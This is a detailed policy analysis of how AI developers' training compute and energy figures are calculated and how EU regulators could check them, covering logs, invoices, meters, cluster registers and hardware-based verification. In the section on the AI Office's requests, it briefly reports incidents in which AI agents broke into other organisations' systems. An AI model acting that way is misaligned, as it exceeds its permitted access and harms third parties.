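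A developer can read its chip-hours from its own logs, which removes the largest source of error. The remaining error comes from the power and the PUE. If the developer used the server's rated maximum power instead of a realistic average, it would report 6,400 MWh when the true figure was about 4,800 MWh. Newkirk and colleagues found that estimates from rated power were typically off by 27% to 37%. Their own model, fitted to the measurements, was off by 11.4%.

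Using the chip's rating instead of the server's causes the opposite error, an underestimate. Ebert and colleagues suggest using the manufacturer's peak power when nobody has measured the power drawn, and describe the result as an upper limit. This is true for the rating of a whole server, but not for the rating of its chips. Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts, so eight of them come to 5.6 kW, well below the 7.7 kW that the servers drew. For the invented run, the chip rating would give 3,500 MWh, over a quarter too low. Newkirk and colleagues report that Meta estimates the footprint of its Llama models from chip ratings. A common method would have to state which rating developers should use.

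### An open model's figures

Few developers publish both chip-hours and energy use. One exception is the group of Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre that developed the open language model Apertus. Their report, *Apertus* (2025), puts the larger version's training compute at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the invented run, and its training energy at about 5,000 MWh.

The match with the invented run is partly coincidence. The Swiss team assumed 560 watts for each module, which combines an AI chip with a conventional processor, and excluded cooling. Its chips also ran for longer. The main run took about 6 million chip-hours, a figure the team calls an underestimate because it excludes loading, failures and downtime.

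Those 6 million hours at 560 watts come to about 3,400 MWh. The 5,000 MWh figure is based instead on the team's estimate that 4,096 chips could realistically train the model in 90 days, including overheads, which makes 8.8 million chip-hours. Both figures are defensible, but the higher one is nearly 50% larger. An official who received only the 6 million hours and the 5,000 MWh could easily conclude that one of them was wrong.

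The energy figure is an estimate, even though the supercomputer's operator was one of the developers. Developers with access to the machines may still not publish a meter reading.

### Experiments, failed runs and idle chips

The successor to Apertus shows how much the system boundary matters. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports about 1,100 MWh for the logged production runs, which trained the existing models further. This figure excludes post-training (the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions), evaluation, experiments and the time when reserved chips sat idle. The paper's figure for the whole project is about 5,000 MWh, or about four and a half times as much, and it still excludes idle time.

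The final run's share of a project's emissions varies just as widely elsewhere. Bashir and colleagues report that it was about half for OLMo, an open language model, 37% for BLOOM, and only 4% for Moshi, a speech model that a new laboratory built from scratch. If energy use divides in the same way, the project behind the hypothetical 5,000 MWh run could have used 10,000 MWh or 125,000 MWh in total.

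ISO 14044, the international standard for assessing a product's environmental impact over its life, allows only minor omissions, typically below 1% of energy or mass, so developers following it could not leave out their experiments. However, they leave out failed experiments when they count FLOP for the AI Act. If a developer included experiments in its energy figure but not in its compute figure, dividing one by the other would not be a sound way to check whether the two are consistent.

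Idle chips are a smaller problem if a developer plans well. If the 2,000 chips in the hypothetical run waited 30 days for their next job, they would use about 390 MWh at the idle power that Newkirk and colleagues measured, or 8% of the run's energy. The idle share for BLOOM was four times as high. Somebody has to decide whether to count this idle energy toward the finished run, the next one or neither.

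### Shared buildings, chip manufacture and later use

When several customers share a building, the energy used for cooling has to be divided among them. The usual method multiplies each customer's server energy by the same PUE. Another method would count only the extra cooling that a training run caused. At a PUE of 1.2, the hypothetical run is assigned about 830 MWh of overhead. If the site would have used half of that anyway, the run caused only about 420 MWh, and its total falls from 5,000 to 4,600 MWh. How to divide the overhead is a real problem of principle, but at an efficient site the choice of method changes the total by less than a tenth.

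Making chips also uses energy, but this is separate from the electricity used in training, and a developer cannot meter it. Bashir and colleagues cite studies that attribute about 14.5% of total emissions to making the hardware, or add 20% to 30% to account for it. To estimate this energy, the developer would have to get figures from the manufacturer and divide them among all the models that the same chips train over several years. Reporting this estimate separately would keep its uncertainty out of the much more accurate figure for training electricity.

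Some researchers also want to divide a model's training energy among the requests it later answers. The result depends on how many requests the model is expected to answer. For a hypothetical model that took 5 gigawatt-hours to train, each request would carry 5 watt-hours of training energy if the model answered a billion requests, but only 0.05 watt-hours if it answered 100 billion. The developer cannot know the number of requests in advance, and may never know it for an open model that anyone can download.

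This method also risks double counting. Thousands of companies run Meta's Llama 3, and if each reported the full training emissions, the total would be thousands of times too high, while if each left them to somebody else, nobody would report them. Bashir and colleagues discuss letting only the developer report them. That would suit a regulator because the developer could report the training total once, without forecasting anything.

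### From electricity to emissions

Emissions figures for the same electricity can differ greatly depending on the accounting method. Location-based accounting uses the average emissions of the grid that supplies the data centre. Market-based accounting uses the company's electricity contracts, including those for clean power from elsewhere, and its clean-energy certificates.

Bashir and colleagues report that the French grid used to train BLOOM emitted 57 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, and the American grid used to train GPT-3 emitted 429. The hypothetical run would cause about 285 tonnes of emissions on the French grid and 2,100 tonnes on the American one. If the developer trained in the United States but bought enough certificates to cover the whole run, it could report close to zero under the market-based method, but its location-based figure would still be 2,100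 tonnes.

Both methods are reasonable. Location-based figures describe the power system that supplied the run, and market-based figures credit a company for paying for clean electricity. That credit is doubtful when the certificates come from a solar farm that produced nothing while the chips were running. Matching purchases to consumption hour by hour would reduce this problem, but few companies report that way. Another dispute is whether to use the grid's average emissions or those of the extra power station that starts up to meet new demand.

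None of this affects a figure in MWh. Anyone who knows how much electricity was used, where and when can apply either method later, but a total in tonnes is hard to convert back into electricity.

### The 2019 estimate and its correction

The best-known error in this field happened because outsiders lacked two of the inputs. Strubell and colleagues worked out their 2019 figure for Google's architecture search in four steps, from what Google's researchers had published:

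1. The search took 979 million training steps. A large version of the model needed 84 hours for 300,000 steps on eight Nvidia chips, so the search would take 274,120 hours.
2. A machine with eight such chips drew 1,515 watts, including its processors and memory.
3. The average PUE at the time was 1.58, which brought the total to about 656 MWh.
4. At the average emissions of US electricity, this made 284 tonnes.

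The arithmetic was correct, but the first step assumed a full-size model, when the model actually used was a smaller stand-in with smaller batches of data. That difference accounts for a factor of 18.7 in the error, according to Google Research's *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training*. Google's more efficient chips and data centres account for another factor of about five, which brings the corrected figure to 3.2 tonnes.

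The table by Strubell and colleagues also lists 32,623 hours on Google's own chips, based on the speed of the smaller model. They gave no energy figure for that line because Google had not published the chip's power draw. With that number, they could have come close to the corrected total of 7.5 MWh, which works out to about 230 watts over those hours.

Patterson and colleagues, who included everyone who wrote the original search paper, agreed that the details needed for an accurate estimate were scattered across several of its subsections. Later papers added to the error by treating the emissions from the search as those from training the model it found, although the search had produced about 1,300 times as much. Another Google paper, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), puts the errors in such outside estimates at factors of 100 to 100,000.

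Google's correction is convincing, even though Google had an obvious interest in a low number and only Google could see the underlying records. It identifies specific wrong inputs, and the first paper's own table supports it. A developer reporting on its own run would have known the size of the task and the type of chip. The case is therefore good evidence that outsiders have trouble estimating training energy, but it gives little reason to think developers would have trouble measuring it.

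### Why figures per chatbot request vary

The energy figures that most people have seen concern inference and include no training energy.

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 0.24 watt-hours | The median text prompt to Google's Gemini |
| 0.31 watt-hours | A median from Microsoft Research |
| 0.34 watt-hours | The "average" ChatGPT query, from a blog post by OpenAI's chief executive |
| 3 watt-hours | An outside guess at a ChatGPT request: ten times a 2009 Google search |
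| 18 watt-hours | An outside estimate for a medium-length request to OpenAI's GPT-5 |

The three company figures measure different things, although they look consistent. A few very long requests can raise an average a great deal but hardly affect a median, which is the value for the middle request. The companies also include different equipment and explain their methods in different levels of detail. Luccioni and colleagues showed that the 3 watt-hour figure did not come from a measurement of ChatGPT.

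Some models, called reasoning models, now write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Ebert and colleagues (2026) report that in one benchmark these models used on average 30 times as much energy as models without that ability. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, so its 18 watt-hours may be compatible with the 0.24 watt-hours for a short question to another system.

*Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) examines estimates made by multiplying a typical energy figure per prompt by an organisation's number of prompts. It models AI use at Australian universities, with separate types of request such as chat, coding and long documents. In the model, the most demanding 10% of requests used about 60% of the electricity.

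For example, suppose nine of ten requests use 0.24 watt-hours each and the tenth uses 3.24. The total is 5.4 watt-hours, 60% of it from the tenth request. Multiplying the median by ten gives only 2.4 watt-hours.

The other source of error is that one visible prompt can trigger several model calls, for instance when an AI agent searches, writes code and checks the result. Because of both effects, the simple multiplication left out about 70% of the electricity under present use, and 93% in a 2030 scenario with heavy use of agents. A university with 20,000 students would need about 17 MWh a year now, with a range of 3 to 47 MWh, and up to 287 MWh in the 2030 scenario, which also has a wide range.

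Garland and Heneghan used the designs of four open models as stand-ins for the secret ones, rather than metering any commercial service. They also chose the mix of request types themselves, so the exact percentages depend on both choices. The direction of the error is more certain, since the mean will exceed the median wherever a few requests are far larger than the rest. A regulator would find an annual total in MWh more useful than a figure for a typical request.

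### Technical standards

There is a settled standard for buildings. EN 50600-4-2, the European standard for calculating PUE, tells operators where to measure. For a single model, developers can draw on several partial standards and benchmarks:

- **Life-cycle standards:** ISO 14044 and its relatives set out a general procedure, but they leave the choices specific to AI open.
- **Training benchmarks:** MLPerf, an industry test of computing speed, accepts power measurements. The largest run that Newkirk and colleagues took from it used 64 servers for about an hour, far below commercial scale.
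- **Inference benchmarks:** The AI Energy Score compares how much energy different models use for the same tasks. It does not cover training.

AI training has no category rules like those that makers of many physical products follow. Those rules specify which stages and equipment every manufacturer must include, so that customers can compare the results. The European Commission has ordered a study of methods but has not adopted rules of its own.

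Bashir and colleagues think a full set of rules would be premature, but they do not want developers to wait for one. They propose that developers start with the final training run, count all the power its servers draw, including idle power and the building's overhead, and document an estimate of everything left out. Energy used in experiments would be added once developers had collected the data. Questions that need general agreement, such as how to divide a shared cluster's energy use or which emissions method to use, would come last.

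All of them work for Amazon, which rents out computers for AI training and would have to supply many of the figures. They say cloud customers can already get what they need for the first stage from the large providers' sustainability tools. Two years earlier, Ebert and colleagues had found that cloud platforms did not give customers proper power reports. The newer tools may have partly fixed this, but Google's and Microsoft's are designed to report emissions, and a developer filling in the Model Documentation Form needs energy use in MWh.

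Both proposals otherwise start with the electricity used by all the servers in a run and multiply it by PUE to account for the building's overhead. A standard limited to the final run could adopt this method now if it also specified which power rating to use when there is no meter. It would not settle how to count experiments, which use most of the energy for some models.

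## How reported figures are checked

Regulators largely take developers' compute and energy figures on trust. In the EU, the AI Office can demand the records behind these figures, and with good records it could catch a figure that is wrong by a factor of two or more. It cannot measure a training run itself, and by early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had asked any developer about compute or energy.

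Checking a declared figure is a different task from making sure that no training run goes undeclared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on this distinction. It deals with states that might hide violations from one another, which is a harder problem than a regulator has with companies that want to sell in its market. But a regulator that only checks the reports it receives can also miss undeclared runs, because it learns nothing about companies that send no reports.

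### Comparing the two compute counts

An official could check figures like those from the hypothetical run in the earlier sections. The developer reports 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 5,000 MWh for a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. The run used 2,000 chips for 87 days, or 4.17 million chip-hours.

The easiest check is to estimate training compute from the model's size and data, estimate it again from the chips, and divide the larger result by the smaller. Erben and colleagues write that the two estimates can differ by up to a factor of two for innocent reasons. They would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that the developer has broken the rules.

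Letting the two counts differ by a factor of ten is too generous when the figure is compared with a threshold. Suppose one count came to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the other to 5 × 10²⁵. They differ by a factor of just over eight, yet the first is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and the second is five times the threshold. It would make more sense to ask for an explanation when the counts differ by more than a factor of two, and to suspect a violation when they differ by more than a factor of ten.

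Close agreement proves little if the developer used the parameter-based formula to calculate its utilisation, because the two counts then match automatically. An official therefore needs the inputs as well as the totals. For models above the threshold, Erben and colleagues would have the developer's notification include:

- the number and type of chips set aside for each phase of training, and how they are connected
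- the expected utilisation, and the length of the numbers the chips will work with
- the estimation method and its assumptions, including the size of the dataset
- the shortest and longest planned training times, with a timeline

They cite Meta's Llama 3 paper as an example of this kind of documentation, although it lacks full information on the training data and specific dates. A company that publishes that much voluntarily can presumably give a regulator the rest in confidence.

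### Chip-hours, invoices and electricity

Chip-hours limit how much compute a run could have used. At peak speed, the 2,000 chips would have performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 4.17 million chip-hours. The reported 6 × 10²⁴ is 40% of that, which is a normal utilisation. A report of 2 × 10²⁴ would imply a utilisation of 13%, which is implausibly low, and the official would have good reason to ask what else the chips were doing. For this run, the check would expose a report that was less than half the true figure, but not one that was a quarter too low.

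The chip-hours come from the developer's logs. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company has its own record, because it bills by the hour. Ansari rates billing records as usable today, the highest of four grades of readiness.

An invoice also covers experiments and other work on the rented chips, so it gives an upper limit for the training run. That limit can be enough to show that the run was below the threshold. Suppose the invoice shows 6 million chip-hours, 1.83 million more than the developer declared. If all the extra hours had gone into training at 40% utilisation, the total would be 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below the threshold, and the official would not need to check further. If the invoice showed 8 million hours, the highest plausible total would be 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer would have to account for the extra hours.

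The invoice total is a weaker check. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million, which would put the hypothetical run at about $4.2 million. But prices vary between contracts, and the price of the same amount of computing falls by roughly a quarter each year.

Electricity use provides another check on the chip-hours. Dividing the 5,000 MWh by the building's PUE of 1.2 leaves about 4,170 MWh for the servers. At 1 kW per chip, that is 4.17 million chip-hours, the same as in the logs. A meter reading of 7,500 MWh would give 6.25 million chip-hours, 50% more than the logs show. The power per chip is uncertain by up to about a third, which could explain a 20% gap but not one of 50%.

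Checking chip-hours by working backwards from reported energy works only if somebody metered the electricity. If the developer estimated its energy by multiplying its chip-hours by an assumed power, the calculation returns the same chip-hours, whether or not they were right. The official should be able to tell which kind of figure it is from the method description in the Model Documentation Form.

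| Comparison | Error it would reveal | Who supplies the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter-based count against hardware-based count | More than about a factor of two | The developer |
| Reported compute against chip-hours | A figure less than about half the true one | The developer |
| Declared chip-hours against cloud invoices | Missing hours, but not what the chips did in them | The cloud company |
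| Chip-hours against metered electricity | More than about a third | The developer or the data centre |

These checks are good enough for a model far from the threshold. A developer that had used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reported 9 × 10²⁴ would have understated its compute by a factor of more than five, and every comparison based on sound records would show the error. If the true figure were 1.2 × 10²⁵, the same report would be only 25% too low, and the official probably couldn't tell.

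Comparisons are also better at finding mistakes than fraud. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that an authority could not detect fraudulent reports this way, because it can only compare documents. To confirm a figure directly, the authority, or someone it trusts, would need access to the hardware. Evidence from another company is the next best option, though it is weaker when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as at Google.

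The Commission's annual electricity totals for individual data centres add little, because they cover everything in the building and many sites have not reported.

### Registers of large clusters

To find undeclared runs, officials need to know who could have carried one out. Erben and colleagues suggest mapping large computing clusters and their owners. Some of this information is public. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips. Governments could get more by requiring owners to report their clusters, as the rescinded American order did, or by requiring chip sellers to disclose large sales.

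The American cluster threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, which would be far too high for Europe. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would pass the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in three days. About 3,200 H100s could reach it in 90 days, so a register meant to cover every run above it would have to include clusters of a few thousand chips.

Erben and colleagues think a register is practical partly because so few companies have clusters large enough for such runs. This is truer of runs of 10²⁶ FLOP than of 10²⁵, and the number of such companies will grow as chips get faster and cheaper. In Europe, data centre reporting rules already apply at this scale. Operators must report at 500 kW, and a cluster of 3,200 H100s draws about 3 MW. The Commission could build a first list of sites from the database of these reports if more operators complied and the form included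 a question about AI chips.

A register is also limited because it records capacity rather than use. The owner of 50,000 chips may have used them all year to answer chatbot requests rather than to train models. Baker and colleagues therefore treat accounting for the work done at known data centres and looking for hidden ones as separate tasks.

Governments can look for hidden sites with satellite images, heat sensing and electricity data. Ansari notes that electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, for example, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate. Because such monitoring is intrusive, Erben and colleagues would keep it as a last resort for companies suspected of persistent fraud. That seems right for the AI Act, where a missing notification may be just a counting error.

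### Reports from cloud companies

Most AI developers rent at least some of their computers, so cloud companies can often see large training runs that regulators can't. A "know your customer" rule would require cloud companies to identify anyone renting more than a set amount of computing power, much as banks must identify clients to prevent money laundering. The rescinded American order required cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models on their machines.

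Ansari describes a version in which the cloud company adds up each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's data or code, and issues a warning at set fractions of the regulatory threshold. With H100s at 40% utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, so a warning at half that threshold would come after about 3.5 million.

A customer could have used those hours for something other than training. Software can classify the work from signs such as power use and network traffic, and Ansari reports that it has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But if training runs are rare, most of the flags could be wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 large jobs are training runs, and the software misclassifies 5% of the training runs and 5% of the other jobs. It would correctly flag 19 training runs and wrongly flag 49 other jobs. The flags would help an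 official decide whom to ask, but they wouldn't be proof. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who try to disguise their work.

The main obstacle is legal. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, so the EU would have to apply its law abroad or reach agreements with other governments, above all the United States. They suggest that developers could instead voluntarily ask their cloud companies for records and submit them as proof of compliance.

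The AI Office can demand information from a developer, which has its own invoices wherever the data centre is, so the Office may not need to rely on goodwill to check reported figures. Officials could use the invoices as a second source on any company they had reason to question, but this would not uncover a company that nobody suspects.

### Whistleblowers

A large training run involves engineers, managers and often a cloud company's staff, and any of them may know that a reported figure is wrong. The AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which protects against retaliation, to people who report violations of the Act. The AI Office now has a confidential reporting tool. Erben and colleagues leave open whether the directive is enough or developers' employees need more specific protection.

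Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, since other fields already have them. They also suggest interviewing staff and comparing their answers. How well either method works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to their employer, which nobody can measure in advance.

Whistleblowers are most useful for exposing omissions that documents don't reveal. A cloud invoice cannot show that a developer left its synthetic data out of the total, but the engineer who generated the data would know. Even so, an employee may not recognise such an omission as a violation, because the Commission's rules on what to count are unclear in places. Clearer rules would also make violations easier for employees to recognise.

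### How outsiders estimate undisclosed compute

Journalists and researchers often rely on estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, co-wrote the study by Erben and colleagues. Epoch can use the parameter-based formula when a developer discloses a model's size and training data, or the hardware-based one when it discloses chips and training time. Often a company publishes none of these, so estimators have to piece the inputs together from interviews, news reports and comparable models.

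An imprecise estimate can still be useful. Suppose an outsider knows only that a developer trained a model on 20,000 H100s. Large runs usually take two to six months, at 20% to 60% utilisation. The lowest combination gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the highest about 1.9 × 10²⁶, a ninefold range. Even the low estimate is above the EU threshold, so the outsider could say with some confidence that the model exceeded it and ask why it was missing from the Commission's list.

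When nothing is known about the hardware, an estimator can work backwards from the model's performance:

1. Researchers have found that a language model's error in predicting unseen text falls smoothly as its size, data and compute increase.
2. That error, in turn, predicts how well the model will do on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability.
3. An estimator can therefore take a benchmark score and infer roughly how much compute a model would need to reach it.

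Erben and colleagues suggest using this method to spot-check models that developers have reported as clearly below the threshold. It requires no confidential information and could also reveal undeclared models.

Training methods keep improving, which makes estimates of a model's compute from its scores less reliable. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given score, an estimate based on older models will be twice the true figure. A small model trained using a larger one may also score higher than its compute would suggest. In either case, an honest developer could appear to have under-reported its compute.

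Companies sometimes dispute public estimates of their training compute. Anthropic, for example, stated in December 2026 that estimates for its models had typically been too high. Outsiders cannot tell whether such a correction is right without the underlying records. An outside estimate can therefore give a regulator a reason to start an inquiry, but it is too weak to justify a fine.

### Checks built into hardware

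Some researchers want the chips, or devices attached to them, to produce evidence that does not depend on the developer's word. None of the proposals below is ready for regulators to use.

| Proposed check | How it would work | What stands in the way | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metering on the chip | The chip counts its own operations | No working prototype built for this purpose | Total operations |
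| Guarantee processor | A second processor, sealed in with the AI chip, monitors what goes in and out | Several unsolved technical problems | Potentially only a yes or no |
| Network taps | Devices record the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The taps and the method of analysis both need development | Sensitive data, unless the analysis stays confidential |
| Sensors and partial re-runs | Power meters estimate the total computing, and trusted chips repeat part of the declared training | Unsolved technical problems, and a separate secure cluster | The model, data and code, inside the secure cluster |

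Metering on the chip is the most direct way to check reported figures. Nvidia's H100 already contains counters for operations, memory use and power, though Nvidia intended them for engineers rather than inspectors. Ansari thinks they could be adapted for domestic regulation in the near term if companies cooperate. Space on the chip is not the problem, since one design for purpose-built security circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100.

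Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms for checking reported figures, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work began at the end of 2026, regulators could rely on the results some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Baker and colleagues believe that owners could add network taps and sensors to existing chips, so these might come sooner.

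The guarantee processor would do the most to protect trade secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a sealed unit that could confirm that training a model took less than a given number of FLOP without disclosing the exact number. The units would combine their records across thousands of chips, and the regulator would receive only the conclusion. If anyone tampered with the seal, the unit would erase the secret key it uses to sign its statements.

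A confirmation of this kind would suit the EU threshold well, since the AI Office mainly needs to know whether a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations. It would not satisfy the documentation duty, which requires developers to report the amount. Somebody would also still have to decide what belongs in the total, such as whether to count the operations that generated synthetic data, and program the unit accordingly.

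Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. Their design could also enforce rules as well as check figures, because the same unit could refuse to run a job that broke a rule or lacked a licence. This would give whoever controlled the rules a great deal of power. Baker and colleagues advise caution about devices that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

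The AI Office may not need the strongest form of hardware verification. Proposals for international treaties assume a government that is determined to conceal violations and has an intelligence service to help. A company that sells AI in Europe risks fines, customer complaints and objections from its own employees if it misreports its figures. Ansari argues that even treaties should aim for hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, as in nuclear inspections, rather than tamper-proof hardware.

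### The AI Office's powers

Only the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. The most useful power it gained in August 2026 for checking compute and energy figures is in Article 91, which lets it demand documents and other information, according to 高. Erben and colleagues conclude that the Commission can use this power to request the inputs for each method of counting. Those would include the chip-hours, token counts and utilisation used in the comparisons above, and probably meter readings if the developer has them.

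Access to the model itself, which the Office can obtain under Article 92, would help less. With the model's files, officials could count its parameters, and they could run benchmarks to make a rough estimate from its performance. But a finished model does not come with a reliable record of how many tokens it processed in training or how long the chips ran.

The Office can start with an informal request. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that ignores the first request receives a second, and risks a fine if it doesn't answer that one. A company can therefore gain some time by ignoring the first request.

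The Commission has also drafted procedural rules for investigations and fines. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the AI Office would have five years to impose a fine, and that any of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to ten years in total. Companies would see the Office's case file only through outside advisers. The long period matters for compute figures because an error may be discovered only when details of a model's training emerge through a later model, a lawsuit or a former employee.

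A shortage of staff may limit these checks more than the law does. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Comparing two compute counts takes an afternoon, so a team of that size could do it for every model above the threshold. Reconciling months of cluster logs with invoices and meter readings takes much longer, and the same people also have to test models for dangerous capabilities.

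### What regulators have done so far

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

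In October, Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, links the requests to incidents in which the companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. They cover the same topics as the August requests, so they may be the same ones. The Office sent them after it found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, which suggests that it does not accept whatever a developer chooses to provide.

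The reported topics of the AI Office's requests do not include compute or energy, though the requests may still have touched on them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers in the EU, writes that the Office expects developers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk, and to have drafted their documentation. Training compute is the main numerical criterion for both categories, and the documentation must include energy use. But there is no public evidence that the Office has compared any developer's figures with logs, invoices or meter readings.

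An office with few staff would understandably ask about break-ins first. If a developer has already notified the Commission of its model, an error in its compute figure changes little, because the stricter duties apply anyway. The case for checking is stronger for developers that have reported totals just below 10²⁵ or have not notified the Commission at all, and outside estimates could help the office choose which of them to ask.

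National enforcement is further behind. National authorities will oversee most high-risk systems, whose developers must eventually document their computational resources. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact.

Sometimes there is no figure to check because the developer has used the "N/A" option for training energy. A member of the European Parliament complained that this option exempts developers from something the Act requires, and the Commission answered that it could judge the Code only as a whole. The dispute went to the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. Anjinho closed the inquiry in October 2026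 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data, according to the title of the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

In April 2026, Ansari reviewed the approaches of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on compute figures supplied by developers. None had an independent technical way to confirm that the figures were accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant run. This description fits the EU best, because the American reporting duty had already lapsed and the British AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers, who have no legal duty to report compute.

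The EU's new powers do not change that finding, because they let officials demand evidence but give them no way to take their own measurements. Self-reporting does now depend less on trust, since the AI Office can ask a developer for the chip-hours behind a figure it submits.

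## How the European Union has put off a common energy method

Since August 2025 the EU has required developers of new general-purpose models to record how much energy the models consume, but it has not told them how to calculate the figure. The AI Act lets the European Commission set a common method, and officials said in November 2024 that they would do so once one was ready. Two years later the Commission had ordered a study and consulted the industry but did not appear to have published even a draft method. A member of the European Parliament has complained that the voluntary Code of Practice lets some developers leave out the energy figure.

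### Delaying a duty, a method or enforcement

A government that delays a reporting rule may be delaying the duty to record a figure, the method for calculating it, or enforcement. If it delays the duty, developers don't have to record anything yet. If it delays the method, they must record a figure but can choose how to calculate it. If it delays enforcement, the rule applies but nobody can fine them for ignoring it.

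| | Training energy under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Duty | Applies to new models since 2 August 2025, and to older ones from 2 August 2027 |
| Common method | None, and the Act sets no deadline for one |
| Enforcement | Possible since 2 August 2026 |

Lawmakers set the dates for the duty and its enforcement in the original Act, and those dates apply to all the documentation, not just to energy. Officials have delayed only the method because they thought the science was not ready.

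### The power in Article 53(5)

Article 53(5) lets the Commission specify measurement and calculation methods in a delegated act, so that developers' documentation is "comparable and verifiable". The power covers both training compute and energy.

The Commission could require developers to keep records of their chip-hours and meter readings before it decides whether to count failed experiments. This would make energy figures easier to verify, because officials could trace them back to those records, even if two developers' figures were not yet comparable because they covered different machines or stages of work.

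The Commission has not used this power for compute either, but its July 2025 guidelines explain how to count FLOP. There is no equivalent for energy, probably because no duty depends on the exact number of MWh. A compute figure decides whether a model crosses a threshold, so the Commission needed a counting method before the duties began.

The Act permits but does not require the Commission to adopt a common energy method, so the Commission has not missed a legal deadline. The power to adopt one lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

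At an online event in November 2024, Laura Jugel, a legal officer at the AI Office, said developers would have to track their training energy "as a starting point", and that the Commission had asked standards groups to look for a way to make the documentation comparable. Kilian Gross, a head of unit at the office, said at the same event, "Once we have the methodology, we can put this in a delegated act" (Kroet, *EU Commission aims to regulate environmental impact of AI through delegated act*).

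Irina Orssich, who led the Commission's work on AI policy, said the negotiators had discussed AI's effect on energy consumption, but the Act itself contained little on the subject because "it was hardly possible to measure it".

That claim is too strong as a description of training a single model, because Patterson and colleagues had published measured figures for several large models in 2021. Orssich added that the negotiators could not find a legally measurable way to express the effect, which is more defensible. People knew how to measure energy use, but they had not agreed on which meters and runs a law should count.

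The order of events Gross sets out was also a choice, because Article 53(5) does not require the Commission to wait for a standards group to agree on a method. The Commission could have written a simple method for the final training run and revised it later.

### The request to the standards bodies

The Act separately requires the Commission to ask European standards bodies for standards on the energy and resource use of AI. These would be harmonised standards, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with an EU law.

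According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Energy and resource efficiency*, an undated page from the German network regulator, one request to the standards bodies covers the resources that high-risk systems use over their lifetime and the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. The bodies had not delivered the standards, so the detailed documentation requirements were still undefined. The European Parliament's timeline appears to conflict with this account, because in October 2026 it still listed the request for standards on general-purpose models as a future step. The two sources may refer to different requests, one about energy and one about developers' other duties.

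Even a finished standard for energy-efficient development might not settle how to calculate a model's energy use. It could recommend better chips and shorter training runs without specifying whether to count the energy used by idle servers.

The Commission must report on the progress of these standards by 2 August 2028, four years after the Act entered into force. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) notes that the report may lead to binding measures if the standards prove insufficient. If the Commission waited for that report to act, developers would by then have spent three years documenting energy use without a common method.

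### The study and the consultation

The Commission has also paid for a study on measuring and promoting energy-efficient, low-emission AI. It ran a consultation for the study from 7 April to 15 May 2026. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) gives the closing date. The consultation opened eight months after developers had to start recording their energy use and 17 months after Gross's remark.

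Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU* reports that the Commission wanted to hear from companies of all sizes that develop or use general-purpose models, and from the suppliers of their components and services. These groups were well placed to say how easily companies can get the data needed to assess energy use, which was one of the main questions. If cloud companies already provide usable readings, developers have little excuse for leaving the energy field empty.

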